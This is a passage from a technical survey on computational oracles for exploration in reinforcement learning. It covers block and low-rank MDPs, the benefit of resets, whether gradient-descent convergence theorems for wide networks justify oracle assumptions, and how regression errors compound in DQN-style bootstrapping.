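Rohatgi and Foster instead have the agent guess y after seeing x₁ but before seeing x₂. If it guesses a, it next sees x₂ with probability 1 − (a − y)², and a blank screen otherwise. To reach a particular hidden state s as often as possible, a policy must therefore predict y well from x₁ on the examples where x₂ comes from s.

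In the motion-sensor example, a good cover contains one policy for each position of the door in the second picture. The "open" policy predicts 0.2 when the first picture shows an open door and 0.9 when it shows a shut one. The "shut" policy swaps these predictions. To combine the policies into one predictor, the reduction uses one-context regression to choose between them based on x₂. For each policy π, it fits the squared error (π(x₁) − y)² as a function of x₂. When the second picture shows an open door, the expected error is 0.125 for the "open" policy and 0.615 for the "shut" policy, so the predictor uses the "open" policy. One-context regression also reduces to exploration, so the construction needs only an exploration algorithm.

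The proof requires a regularity condition on Φ. The class must include two hidden states that any learner can recognise whatever the true decoder is, such as a blank screen and a "you win" screen. One can add such states to any class without changing the regression problem much. Under this condition, two-context regression is a minimal oracle, the first known for exploration in block MDPs.

### What resets add

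Reset access, which lets the learner return to any observation it has already seen, removes the need for two-context regression.

Without resets, the learner will almost never see the same picture twice, so it has to learn a rule that works for pairs of pictures. With resets, it can save a few pictures and try actions from each of them thousands of times. Rohatgi and Foster's algorithm saves m observations, repeatedly picks one of them and an action at random, and records the next observation. For each saved observation x⁽ⁱ⁾ and action a, it then asks the oracle to predict from the next observation alone whether it came from that pair. The answer is

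T(s'|s_i, a) / Σ_{j,b} T(s'|s_j, b),

where s' is the hidden state of the next observation and s_j that of the j-th saved one. Only s' varies within each regression, so one-context regression is enough.

Suppose the learner has saved one picture of an open door and one of a shut door, and the only action is to push. An open door stays open when pushed, and a shut door opens 90% of the time. If the next picture shows an open door, the probability that it came from the saved shut door is 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or about 0.47. If it shows a shut door, the probability is 1. Predicting the source therefore separates the two states, even though nobody has labelled a picture "open" or "shut".

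One-context regression is therefore enough with resets, but the noisy-parity theorem shows that it isn't enough without them. Rohatgi and Foster describe this as the first provable computational benefit of resets. Earlier work had shown only that resets can reduce the number of samples. The regression accuracy is also less extreme, since the tolerance γ is now the eighth root of the error instead of the sixteenth.

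| Oracle | Necessary for exploring block MDPs? | Sufficient with ordinary episodes? | Sufficient with resets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | trivially | no, if regression over Φ is intractable | no, if noiseless regression over Φ is intractable |
| One-context regression | yes with episodes; only the noiseless version is known to be with resets | no, under the noisy-parity assumption | yes |
| Two-context regression | yes with episodes, if Φ is regular | yes | yes |
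| Min-max over decoders and label functions | unknown | yes | yes |

The benefit depends on having a class of decoders. Li's lower bounds apply to a learner that has only a policy class and can restart episodes from a fixed distribution. In one construction, a hidden sequence of √H actions repeats √H times during the episode. Despite this repetition, the learner can't use restarts to work out the sequence one action at a time.

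### Low-rank environments are harder

In a low-rank MDP the natural counterpart of one-context regression assumes that

E[y | x, a] = φ(x, a)·θ

for an unknown feature map φ in a known class and an unknown vector θ. If the learner already has a policy cover, this oracle is enough to optimise any reward with PSDP. Rohatgi and Foster prove that it is not enough to find the cover, even with resets.

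In their example, observations are points in n-dimensional space. A decoder reports which side of a hyperplane a point lies on, so there are only two hidden states at each step. As in a block MDP, the current observation affects what happens next only through its hidden state. But the probability of each possible next observation can depend in any way on that next observation, not just on its side of the hyperplane. This small relaxation makes exploration intractable.

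The environment is a combination lock. The next observation comes from one of two clouds of points, depending on whether the agent has played the right actions so far. A hyperplane almost separates the clouds, but its direction is secret. A learner who doesn't know the direction can't efficiently distinguish either cloud from one fixed "null" distribution, so the right action seems to have the same effect as any other.

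Labelling observations with actions doesn't solve the problem, because the labels don't fit the regression oracle's assumption. The oracle requires the probability of each label to be the same for all observations from one hidden state, as it would be in a block MDP. Here the probability can vary between points on the same side of the hyperplane.

The hardness comes from continuous learning with errors, a version of the learning-with-errors problem from the opening section. This problem is hard if, as assumed, it is hard to find short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. The regression problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, so the separation is sharper than the one based on noisy parities, where regression was slow too. Finding a useful cover is hard only computationally, since a polynomial number of samples is enough.

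Rohatgi and Foster suggest that the important difference between block MDPs and low-rank MDPs is in the ratios of transition probabilities. In a block MDP, the ratio T(x'|x, a)/T(x'|x̃, ã) depends on x' only through its hidden state, so regression can estimate it. In a low-rank MDP, the ratio need not be linear in the features. An oracle that could estimate such ratios might extend the theory beyond block MDPs.

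### Why some oracles ask for more

The hyperplane example also shows how much stronger an agnostic oracle is than a realizable one. Regression takes polynomial time if the chance of each label depends only on the side of the hyperplane, but agnostic learning of the same class, where labels are arbitrary, is cryptographically hard. An algorithm that needs an agnostic oracle may be unusable on a class where realizable regression is easy. RVFS, an earlier method for exploring with resets, needs an agnostic oracle even in block MDPs.

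In block MDPs, a proper regression oracle has to return a decoder from Φ together with a function of the hidden state. Rohatgi and Foster doubt that a proper oracle could ever be necessary for reinforcement learning, because the learner's final policies need not have this form. The lower bounds of Golowich and colleagues also apply to proper oracles, so requiring properness makes one-context regression harder but still not sufficient.

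The min-max oracles in MOFFLE and VoX solve the problem of missing labels by searching over label functions. But this moves the difficult search into the oracle, which is then harder to implement than plain minimisation. For block MDPs the extra maximisation is unnecessary, because the two-context oracle is enough.

### Counting the calls to supervised learning

*Breaking the Computational Barrier*, a paper by Huang, Li, Liang and Yang from May 2026, compares oracles for low-rank MDPs by how many supervised learning calls it takes to implement them. It covers three tasks that algorithms often treat as a single step:

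- **Policy evaluation** estimates the value of a given policy in a given model.
- **Policy planning** finds the best values in a given model.
- **Constrained planning** finds the highest values over all models that fit the data, as optimistic algorithms require.

Evaluation needs one regression, which the learner fits to the total rewards from simulating the policy in the model. The regression's loss may exceed the minimum by up to ε²/H, where ε is the desired accuracy of the values. Planning works backwards through H regressions. Each regression's targets contain a maximum over actions, computed from the previous fit. In the analysis, errors can grow by a factor of KC per step, where C measures how well the training distribution covers the next states, so each regression needs accuracy of about ε²(KC)^(−2H). For constrained planning, the best known general method tries every model on a fine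 grid and plans in each one, which multiplies the number of calls by about 2^(d²).

| Task | Supervised learning calls | Accuracy of each call | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 1 | ε²/H | 1 call at 10⁻³ |
| Planning | H | ε²(KC)^(−2H) | 10 calls at 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Constrained planning | H·2^(d²) | ε²(KC)^(−2H) | 10³¹ calls at 10⁻¹⁴ |

The example uses H = 10, d = 10, K = C = 2 and ε = 0.1, and omits constants and logarithms. All entries are upper bounds from known reductions. Nobody has proved matching lower bounds for planning or constrained planning, so a better algorithm could change the ranking.

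The paper's own algorithm, Opt-AC, needs only a form of evaluation. In each iteration it fits a model by maximum likelihood and adds bonuses for unfamiliar features. It then works backwards through the steps, estimates the value of each action given the choices already made for later steps, and picks the best action. With ten steps this takes at most 45 regressions per iteration. In the example above, each regression needs an accuracy of about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is strict but far less strict than what planning needs. The number of episodes is of order H⁵d³K²·ln|Θ|/ε², where Θ is the class of models. This improves on the best earlier bound by a factor of d.

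Picking the best action at each step, from the last to the first, looks a lot like planning. Opt-AC avoids the exponential accuracy requirement partly because it has the easier target of competing only with the policy that is optimal in the real environment. It also assumes a sampling distribution that covers the states this policy would visit in every model the algorithm fits. The large gap between evaluation and planning may therefore be due as much to the assumptions behind each bound as to the tasks themselves.

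The supervised learning oracle used to measure computation is also stronger than Rohatgi and Foster's. It must return a member of the given class whose loss is nearly minimal on any distribution, so it is both proper and agnostic. This makes little difference in the evaluation step, because the features are already fixed and the problem is ordinary linear regression. Fitting the model is harder because it requires searching over classes for both φ* and μ*.

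The experiments in *Breaking the Computational Barrier* provide little evidence about Opt-AC, because the code updates the policy with the rule from soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep reinforcement learning method, instead of the backward procedure in the theorem. Averaged over four random seeds, a version with learned features but no exploration bonus scored 6,152 on the HalfCheetah running task, against 4,994 for SAC, and 2,701 on the Ant task, against 2,081 for SAC. Adding the bonus raised the HalfCheetah score to 6,454 but lowered the Ant score to 1,910.

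### Questions still open at the end of 2026

Rohatgi and Foster ended their 2025 paper with a list of open questions, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have settled any of them.

One open question is whether one-context regression is exactly the minimal oracle when the learner has resets. The known proof that it is necessary covers only noiseless labels. Theorists believe that noise makes learning much harder for some classes, such as parities, so the difference between noiseless and noisy regression could matter. For many natural classes, including hyperplanes, the two problems are about equally hard.

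Another open question is whether two-context regression is necessary when the learner only wants a good policy for one reward. The existing proof of necessity uses two-step environments and requires the learner to find a nearly perfect cover. If the learner only has to reach each state within a constant factor of as often as possible, random play is good enough in two-step environments, and the problem becomes hard only over many steps. Nobody knows how to use two-context regression data to usefully simulate a long episode.

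For low-rank MDPs, it is unknown whether a two-context version of the regression oracle is enough. Rohatgi and Foster give a reason to doubt it. For hyperplanes, such an oracle could probably be built from an algorithm that learns the intersection of two half-spaces. If the oracle were enough, their hardness theorem would imply that learning such intersections is cryptographically hard, a result that seems beyond current proof techniques.

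They also ask whether any algorithm can explore low-rank MDPs in ordinary episodes using only minimisation, when the learner has a class for φ* but none for μ*. Opt-AC gives at most a partial answer. It replaces min-max optimisation with likelihood fitting and regression, but it needs a class that contains μ*, a model it can simulate and a sampling distribution with good coverage.

Two papers from late 2026 on constrained MDPs, where the agent must also keep a second quantity above a threshold, do not help answer which oracle is necessary and which is enough. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) assumes a maximum-likelihood oracle over a class of complete transition models. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) does not need a class for μ*, but at every step of every iteration it calls RepLearn, a subroutine that selects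 a feature map and has the same name as the one in earlier min-max algorithms.

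## Do theorems about training neural networks justify the oracle?

An oracle-efficient algorithm is practical only if some real procedure can replace the oracle. For images and other rich observations, that procedure is nearly always training a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

Most authors who assume an oracle appeal to experience. Dann and colleagues write that practical classifiers "form the core of empirical machine learning", and that effective algorithms for contextual bandits, imitation learning and structured prediction already use a classification oracle. They defend the linear-programming oracle in the same way, saying that outside the linear case such problems "can be practically solved using standard continuous optimization methods". Rohatgi and Foster call the general belief "that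 gradient descent finds good minimizers" the basic ansatz (working assumption) of supervised learning. They say it justifies the success of current methods only intuitively and "to varying extents".

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical approaches to AI alignment, has appealed to proof instead. Kosoy expects deep reinforcement learning algorithms to satisfy regret bounds that nobody can yet write down, and has cited a theorem of Allen-Zhu et al. about three-layer networks as a possible starting point.

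Experience with image classifiers is evidence about reinforcement learning only to the extent that their datasets are alike. A theorem could cover datasets that nobody has tried, but its assumptions and conclusion would have to match what the oracle is supposed to do.

### Why the training error decays exponentially

In 2018 several groups proved that gradient descent reduces the training error of a sufficiently wide network to zero. The simplest proof is that of Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. Their network has one hidden layer of m units:

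f(x) = (1/√m)·Σ_r a_r·max(0, w_r·x).

Each weight vector w_r starts as a draw from a normal distribution. Each a_r is set to +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. Hidden unit r is active on an input x if w_r·x is positive. Training changes the vectors w_r to reduce the squared error ½·Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² on n examples, whose inputs all have length 1.

This loss is not convex in the weights, so Du and colleagues follow the predictions instead. Let u be the list of predictions on the n examples and y the list of labels. A small step that corrects the error on example j also changes the prediction on example i, in proportion to

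H_ij = (x_i·x_j) × (the share of hidden units active on both x_i and x_j).

If the steps are infinitely small, adding up these effects gives du/dt = H(y − u). The squared error therefore changes at the rate

d/dt |y − u|² = −2(y − u)ᵀH(y − u) ≤ −2λ|y − u|²,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H, meaning the smallest value of vᵀHv over all vectors v of length 1. If λ never falls below some λ₀/2, then

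|y − u(t)|² ≤ e^(−λ₀t)·|y − u(0)|².

H is a neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). In an infinitely wide network, H stays constant during training. For Du and colleagues' network, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the entries of this limiting matrix as (x_i·x_j)(π − θ_ij)/(2π), where θ_ij is the angle between inputs x_i and x_j. λ₀ is the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, and is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

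With two inputs at an angle of 60°, λ₀ is 1/3, and the bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in squared error after 14 units of time. If the angle is 1°, λ₀ is about 0.003 and the same reduction may take 1,600 units. Training at this angle is slow when the two labels differ, because it has to raise one prediction and lower the other although nearly the same hidden units determine both.

In a finite network H can change, because units switch on and off as the weights move. Du and colleagues show that a wide network keeps the change small:

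1. As long as the error decays exponentially, the total movement of each weight vector is limited. With probability 1 − δ it is at most about n/(λ₀√(mδ)).
2. A unit can switch on or off for x_i only if w_r·x_i was already close to zero at the start, and few units are that close. If no vector moves further than R, the change in H is at most of order n²R/δ.
3. To keep λ above λ₀/2, R has to be of order δλ₀/n². The movement in the first step shrinks as m grows, so it stays below R once m is at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

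### How wide the network has to be

For 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸, and λ₀ is at most 1/2 because every diagonal entry of the limiting matrix is 1/2. With δ = 0.05, the theorem therefore requires at least 10²³ hidden units, ignoring constants. In 1,000 dimensions, each weight vector starts with a length of about 32, and none may move by more than about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ during training. The permitted step size is so small that reducing the squared error a hundredfold takes about 37 million steps.

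Du and colleagues ran an experiment of this size, with 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, random labels and 100 training steps. In wider networks, the error fell faster, fewer units switched and the weights moved less. This suggests that the proof identifies the right mechanism, even though its constants are useless.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to deep networks, including convolutional and residual ones, and to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step. The width they require is polynomial in n, in the number of hidden layers L and in 1/φ, where φ is the smallest distance between two inputs. They acknowledge that the polynomials are large and attribute most of this to the non-smoothness of the ReLU function, max(0, z). The competing result in *Gradient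 Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) needs smooth activations and, for ordinary deep networks, a width exponential in L. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, calculated that the width Allen-Zhu, Li and Song require grows as n²⁴, and reduced this to n⁸.

Later results require far fewer parameters. For one hidden layer, *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) lowers the requirement to about n², and *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) lowers it to about n^1.5 if the activation is smooth. For deep networks, Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, lower it to the natural limit of about one parameter per example, up to logarithmic factors.

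| Result | Network | Required size | For 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | one hidden layer | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) units | 10²³ units |
| Allen-Zhu, Li and Song | deep | n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ units per layer | 10⁷² units |
| Zou and Gu | deep | n⁸L¹²/φ⁴ units per layer | 10²⁴ units |
| *Towards moderate overparameterization* | one hidden layer | n² parameters | 1,000,000 parameters |
| *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* | one hidden layer, smooth | n^1.5 parameters | 32,000 parameters |
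| Bombari and colleagues | deep, smooth | n parameters | 1,000 parameters |

The last column ignores constants and logarithms and sets L and φ to 1. The logarithms are large in the last row, where the requirement contains the factor (ln n)⁸, which is about 5 million for 1,000 examples. That row's theorem also assumes independent inputs from a well-behaved distribution, layers that don't widen much with depth, and a specially chosen starting point for training.

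Still, Bombari and colleagues show that theory comes close to practice when network size is measured by the number of parameters. About a million parameters are enough to fit random labels on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, and 24 million are enough for 1.2 million images from the larger ImageNet, or about 20 parameters per image in both cases.

Zero training error is also a weaker result than it looks. *Quadratic number of nodes is sufficient to learn a dataset* (2019) points out that n hidden units are enough to fit n examples if gradient descent trains only the output layer. The hidden layer then supplies n random features of each input, so fitting the n labels is ordinary linear regression.

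### Theorem and oracle compared

*Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) divides the error of a trained network on new data into approximation, optimisation and generalisation. The reinforcement learning papers handle approximation by assuming realizability and generalisation through the size of the class, which leaves only optimisation to the oracle. The convergence theorems also concern optimisation, but their guarantees don't closely match what the oracle is assumed to do.

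| | What the oracle must do | What the theorems prove |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | minimise squared error, or the total cost of the chosen actions | gradient descent minimises squared error and some other smooth losses |
| Data | accept any dataset that the algorithm builds | any labels will do, but no two inputs may be too close |
| Class | search a class chosen in advance | the network grows with the number of examples |
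| Result | find the lowest loss in the class, even if it is large | the training loss approaches zero |
| Form of the problem | sometimes handle constraints or a min-max objective | covers one unconstrained minimisation |

The theorems cover the squared loss that a least-squares oracle minimises, but not the total cost that a classification oracle minimises. That cost depends only on which action has the highest score, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and the gradient is zero. Practitioners therefore minimise a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song prove that a wide network reaches 100% accuracy on its training set. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reports that polylogarithmic width is enough with logistic loss and one hidden layer, although that argument uses a property that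 deep networks lack. Both results assume data that the network can classify perfectly. If no policy in the class is perfect, the one with the lowest logistic loss may not have the lowest cost.

**Data.** The theorems allow arbitrary labels, so the invented bonuses of ILOVETOCONBANDITS and the real-or-fake labels of HOMER cause no difficulty in training. Identical inputs with different labels are a problem, because no function can fit both. A learner produces such data when it uses resets to try the same observation many times. It can average the labels of identical inputs, but this is harder for near-duplicates such as successive video frames. Near-duplicates make φ, the minimum distance between inputs, small, and halving φ multiplies the required width by 16 in Zou and Gu's bound and by 256 in Allen-Zhu, Li and Song's.

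An ERM oracle must find the best member of a fixed class, whether that member's loss is 0 or 0.2. The convergence theorems instead assume a network so large that the best loss is always 0. For networks of fixed size, lecture slides from the University of Washington cite proofs that the loss can have many bad local minima, even when the inputs are normally distributed and a network of the same shape generated the labels. Labels generated this way make the problem realizable, which is the most favourable case for a regression oracle.

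**Constraints and min-max objectives.** VALOR's oracle has one constraint for every stored dataset, and MOFFLE's must solve a min-max problem. These convergence theorems cover neither case. Golowich and colleagues observe that min-max optimisation has theoretical and practical difficulties that plain minimisation doesn't. One such difficulty appears when one player chooses a number p to minimise the product pq while another chooses q to maximise it. The solution is p = q = 0, but if the players take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, each step moves them about 0.5% further from it. After 1,000 steps, they are 145 times as far away as when they started.

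### When a network can fit any labels

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones, and ordinary training still reached zero training error. With ten possible labels assigned at random, any predictor is wrong on 90% of new images, so zero training error alone guarantees nothing about new data. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 forum post, argues that this experiment did more than any other to end the optimism of the time about explaining why networks generalise.

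The finite-class bound has the same problem. A class that can produce every yes-or-no labelling of n examples has at least 2^n members. With |Π| = 2^n, the failure probability in the opening section's bound becomes 2·2^n·exp(−2nε²), which can fall below 1 only if ε exceeds √(ln 2/2), about 0.59. A coin toss has an error rate of 0.5, so the bound is uninformative. More data won't help if the network must grow with the data, as the convergence theorems require.

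So the theorems that supply the oracle remove the condition that made its answers useful. The damage to particular algorithms can be severe:

- Suppose there are two actions, both always pay 1, and the learner tosses a fair coin. Importance weighting turns each observed reward into 2. A network that can fit anything will repeat the recorded action on every observation and get an estimated value of 2, although every policy is worth 1.
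- If some function in the class fits every random fluctuation in the regression targets, GOLF will discard the true optimal value function for fitting them worse.
- If the class can take any values at new observations, VALOR's highest and lowest estimates for a new location are always 1 and 0. It then never recognises a state it has seen before, and it explores exponentially many branches.

An optimisation oracle may return any minimiser, and a very wide network has infinitely many. According to slides from Princeton University, small changes to training lead to different solutions, and the path training takes determines how well the solution generalises. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a wide network to act as a learning oracle, in Rohatgi and Foster's sense, that predicts well on new observations. They note that many algorithms work just as well with a learning oracle.

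### Bounds that don't count functions

One way to bound the error on new data without counting the functions in the class is to measure the size of the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, let B be the sum over hidden units of the length of the incoming weight vector times the size of the outgoing weight. With n training examples, the gap between training and test loss is at most of order B/√n for typical losses, however many hidden units the network has. For B = 10 and n = 10,000, B/√n is 0.1.

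In Du and colleagues' network the random starting weights alone make B grow as √m, so the analysis has to measure distance from the starting point instead. If the initial predictions are near zero, the total distance the weights travel is about √(yᵀH⁻¹y). A theorem of Cao and Gu, which *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates, bounds the test error by a multiple of

√(yᵀH⁻¹y/n).

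The value of yᵀH⁻¹y depends on the labels y. For two inputs 1° apart, it is about 2 if both labels are 1, and about 700 if one is 1 and the other −1. The bound is useful when the labelling rule gives similar inputs similar labels. With random labels of ±1, yᵀH⁻¹y is on average at least 2n, so the expression is about √2 or more and the bound guarantees nothing, as it should when labels can't be predicted. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) replaces the fixed kernel with one that changes along the training path.

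The theorem Kosoy mentioned comes closest to providing a learning oracle. *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, 2018) proves that stochastic gradient descent can train a wide network to predict new data nearly as well as the best smaller network with two or three layers and smooth activations. Training takes polynomial time and polynomially many examples. The learning is improper, because the trained network is larger than the networks it is compared with. The theorem covers an agnostic setting, and the number of examples needed can be almost independent of the wide network's parameter count.

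This addresses the problem of the empty bound, and the resulting oracle would suit methods such as FALCON that use plain regression on independent data. How much it covers depends on how smooth the functions are. A smooth activation with very large weights is almost a step function, and the required width grows quickly as the functions bend more sharply. The decoder of a block MDP jumps from one hidden state to another, so a smooth network can approximate it only if the observations of different states are far enough apart.

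### Worst-case hardness

An ERM oracle for classifiers made of three planes could decide whether a graph has a three-colouring, as the opening section showed. Such a classifier is a neural network with three hidden units, one for each plane, and an output unit that outputs yes if the point is on the right side of all three. In 1988 Blum and Rivest proved that training a network with only two hidden units is NP-complete, where training means deciding whether any weights fit a given list of examples.

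In 2021 Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved that training neural networks is ∃R-complete, which means it is computationally equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class ∃R contains NP and is probably larger. Bertschinger and colleagues extended the result to fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. One reason training is probably harder than the problems in NP is that the best weights can be irrational numbers with no short description, so checking a proposed solution isn't straightforward.

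None of this contradicts the convergence theorems. A graph with 100 vertices and 300 edges gives 400 examples, which a network with three hidden units can fit only if the graph has a three-colouring. A very wide network is easy to train on the same examples, but it can fit them whether or not a three-colouring exists, so training it doesn't show whether the graph has one.

When a learner may return a network of any size, proofs of hardness have to rely on cryptographic assumptions. The opening section mentioned such a result for DNF formulas with polynomially many terms. A DNF formula is a small network with one hidden threshold unit for each term, so under the same assumption no efficient method learns all small threshold networks. Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka proved in 2022, again under a cryptographic assumption, that ReLU networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn even when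 the inputs are normally distributed and the labels contain no noise. Golowich and colleagues cite this result when they call prediction intractable in the worst case.

Noisy parities show that a network can be easy to train even when the problem is hard to learn. The example in the opening section has 3,650 random strings of 100 bits, with a quarter of the labels flipped. The strings are all different, so a wide enough network fits every label, including the flipped ones. Its training error is 0, while the true secret mispredicts a quarter of the examples. If polynomial-time training also made the network predict the labels of new strings noticeably better than a coin toss, and this held as the strings got longer, it would refute the noisy-parity assumption.

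### The reply from natural data

The usual reply to hardness results is that learning is easy on natural data, such as images of rooms and roads, which don't encode cryptographic puzzles. Golowich and colleagues accept this reply but explain why it isn't yet a theory. It is hard to say precisely which structure in natural data makes learning tractable, and a growing list of lower bounds shows that the standard assumptions are not enough. For example, the lower bound of Chen and colleagues holds even for normally distributed inputs and noiseless labels, which are about as benign as assumptions get.

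Smoothed analysis was an earlier attempt to explain why some algorithms are fast in practice despite bad worst cases. It succeeded by replacing the worst input with a slightly perturbed one. Nobody has found an equally convincing formal model of "natural data" for deep learning.

The reply is weaker still in reinforcement learning, because only part of the data is natural. The observations may be camera images, but algorithms such as HOMER and ILOVETOCONBANDITS make up many of the labels. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that networks can fit such labels on the training images, but success at recognising cats and traffic signs doesn't show that the fitted networks can predict the same kind of label on new images.

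### Networks that learn features

The kernel theorems have a more basic weakness in a block MDP, where most of the task is finding good features. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the conditions behind the original theory, which include infinite width, infinitely small steps and weights that stay near their initial values. If the hidden units barely change, the network keeps the random features it started with, and training amounts to linear regression on them.

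Real networks can do better than their kernels. When the inputs are normally distributed in d dimensions and the target is a weighted sum of |w_k·x| over d perpendicular directions w_k, gradient descent on a wide two-layer network provably learns the target from polynomially many examples, with an error much smaller than 1/d. No kernel method can get below order 1/d from polynomially many examples. *Regularization Matters* (2018) constructs a distribution that a network with a penalty on its weights learns from about d examples, while the kernel needs about d². The network's sample count assumes that training finds the best penalised network, which the paper proves only for infinite width and noisy gradient descent.

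In *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, Shi, Wei and Liang argue that most analyses of feature learning are specific to one problem, and they offer a common framework for two-layer networks. Three results from 2026 extend the theory in other directions.

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose hidden units square their inputs, with a penalty on the weights. Because of the penalty, the lowest possible loss is usually not zero, so minimising it is closer to an ERM oracle's task than fitting every label is. Theorists already knew training reaches the global minimum if there are at least as many hidden units as input dimensions. The paper finds that fewer units are enough if their number exceeds a threshold set by the rank of the best solution. Regularisation lowers that rank,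 and label noise tends to raise it. Below the threshold, training seems to settle on a solution that depends on the number of units. As before, the guarantee holds only when the network is large enough that its size no longer restricts the solution.

*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) concerns very wide models whose initial weights densely cover the space of possible weights. Earlier work had shown that for some activations, training such models with infinitely small steps can converge only to a global minimum, even though the features change during training. The paper extends this result to two-layer networks with GELU and SiLU, smooth activations common in modern networks, and to a single attention layer. Such a theorem doesn't show that training converges or how long it takes.

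*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers ordinary step sizes and the most realistic networks, including transformers with many layers. Wang proves that from almost every starting point, gradient descent gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes. In the kernel theorems, the squared gradient is always at least a fixed multiple of the loss, which forces the loss to zero. Wang proves a similar inequality, but the multiple depends on the current weights and can become very small.

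Wang also shows that every stationary point outside an exceptional set of volume zero is a global minimum. Training could still approach a bad minimum, because an isolated one is a single point and so has volume zero. The theorem has one advantage for reinforcement learning over the kernel theorems, which require fresh random weights at each oracle call. Practical algorithms usually continue training the network from the previous call, and a result about almost every starting point probably covers that.

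These advances address the class and the architecture in the comparison above, but not the constraints or the min-max objectives. They also deal with one training problem at a time, whereas a value-based learner computes its next regression targets from the network it has just fitted. Guarantees for that loop with very large networks still assume Bellman completeness, which Steier describes as "rarely checkable in practice".

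## How well networks minimise their losses during reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning trains the same network on thousands of problems in sequence, and often computes the labels for each problem from the network's solution to the previous one. The convergence theorems don't cover this setting, so only experiments can show whether gradient descent still minimises the losses as well as an oracle is assumed to.

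### Regression on the learner's own estimates

The standard example is DQN (deep Q-network), a 2015 method for playing Atari video games. Its network Q_θ(s, a), with weights θ, predicts the total future reward after action a in state s. The learner stores its experience in a replay buffer, draws transitions (s, a, r, s') from it and reduces the squared error between Q_θ(s, a) and the label

y = r + γ·max over a' of Q_θ⁻(s', a').

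Here θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Using the network's own estimates as labels is called bootstrapping.

A least-squares oracle works on a fixed dataset, but in DQN errors in the old network get into the new labels, and the buffer fills with whatever states the changing policy visits. The learner also never reinitialises the network. It takes some gradient steps from the current weights and then refreshes the labels, so it may only partly solve each regression problem before moving to the next, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out. A related method, fitted Q-iteration, holds the labels fixed while it trains and then recomputes them. Each round therefore corresponds to an oracle call, which makes the method convenient for experiments.

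### How a small error per call adds up

Suppose an environment has 20 steps, one action and no rewards, so every value is 0. At each step the agent is in state A or B, and both lead to B. The learner fits values backwards from the last step, and each regression comes out 0.01 too high.

If the class contains every function of the state and the data cover both A and B, each fit adds 0.01 to the error already in its labels. The prediction for the first step is then off by 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, or Hε in general. Errors add up in the same way in PSDP's guarantee.

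Now suppose that the data contain only A and the class contains only functions with f(A) = w and f(B) = 2w. The true values are still in the class, at w = 0. The label at A is the previous fit's value at B, which is twice the previous weight, so each call doubles the previous error and adds 0.01. After 20 calls the error is 0.01·(2^20 − 1), or about 10,500, although every call came within 0.0001 of its minimum squared error. Capping predictions at 1 would bound them, but they would reach the cap at the seventh call and be useless from then on.

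Adding an equal amount of data from B slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Both labels are then 2w', where w' is the previous weight, and the best fit is w = 1.2w'. After 20 calls the error is about 1.9. Coverage isn't enough here because the function class is not complete. The labels give A and B the same value, and no function in the class does that unless w = 0.

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the general problem as a mismatch between two measures of error. Computing new labels from the current value function shrinks the largest error over all states, but least-squares fitting controls only the average error over the data, so the two steps combined may not reduce either measure. Divergence seems to be rare in practice, since values diverged in only 0.9% of the paper's experiments with neural networks.

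### Training one network on many problems

Starting from old weights can make a network generalise worse, even in supervised learning. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), Ash and Adams trained an image classifier on part of the CIFAR-10 dataset until it converged, then continued training on the full dataset. It classified new images less accurately than a network trained on the full dataset from fresh weights, and the gap was larger when the initial part was smaller. A warm-started network could therefore minimise its training loss as well as an optimisation oracle requires, yet predict new data less accurately than a learning oracle requires.

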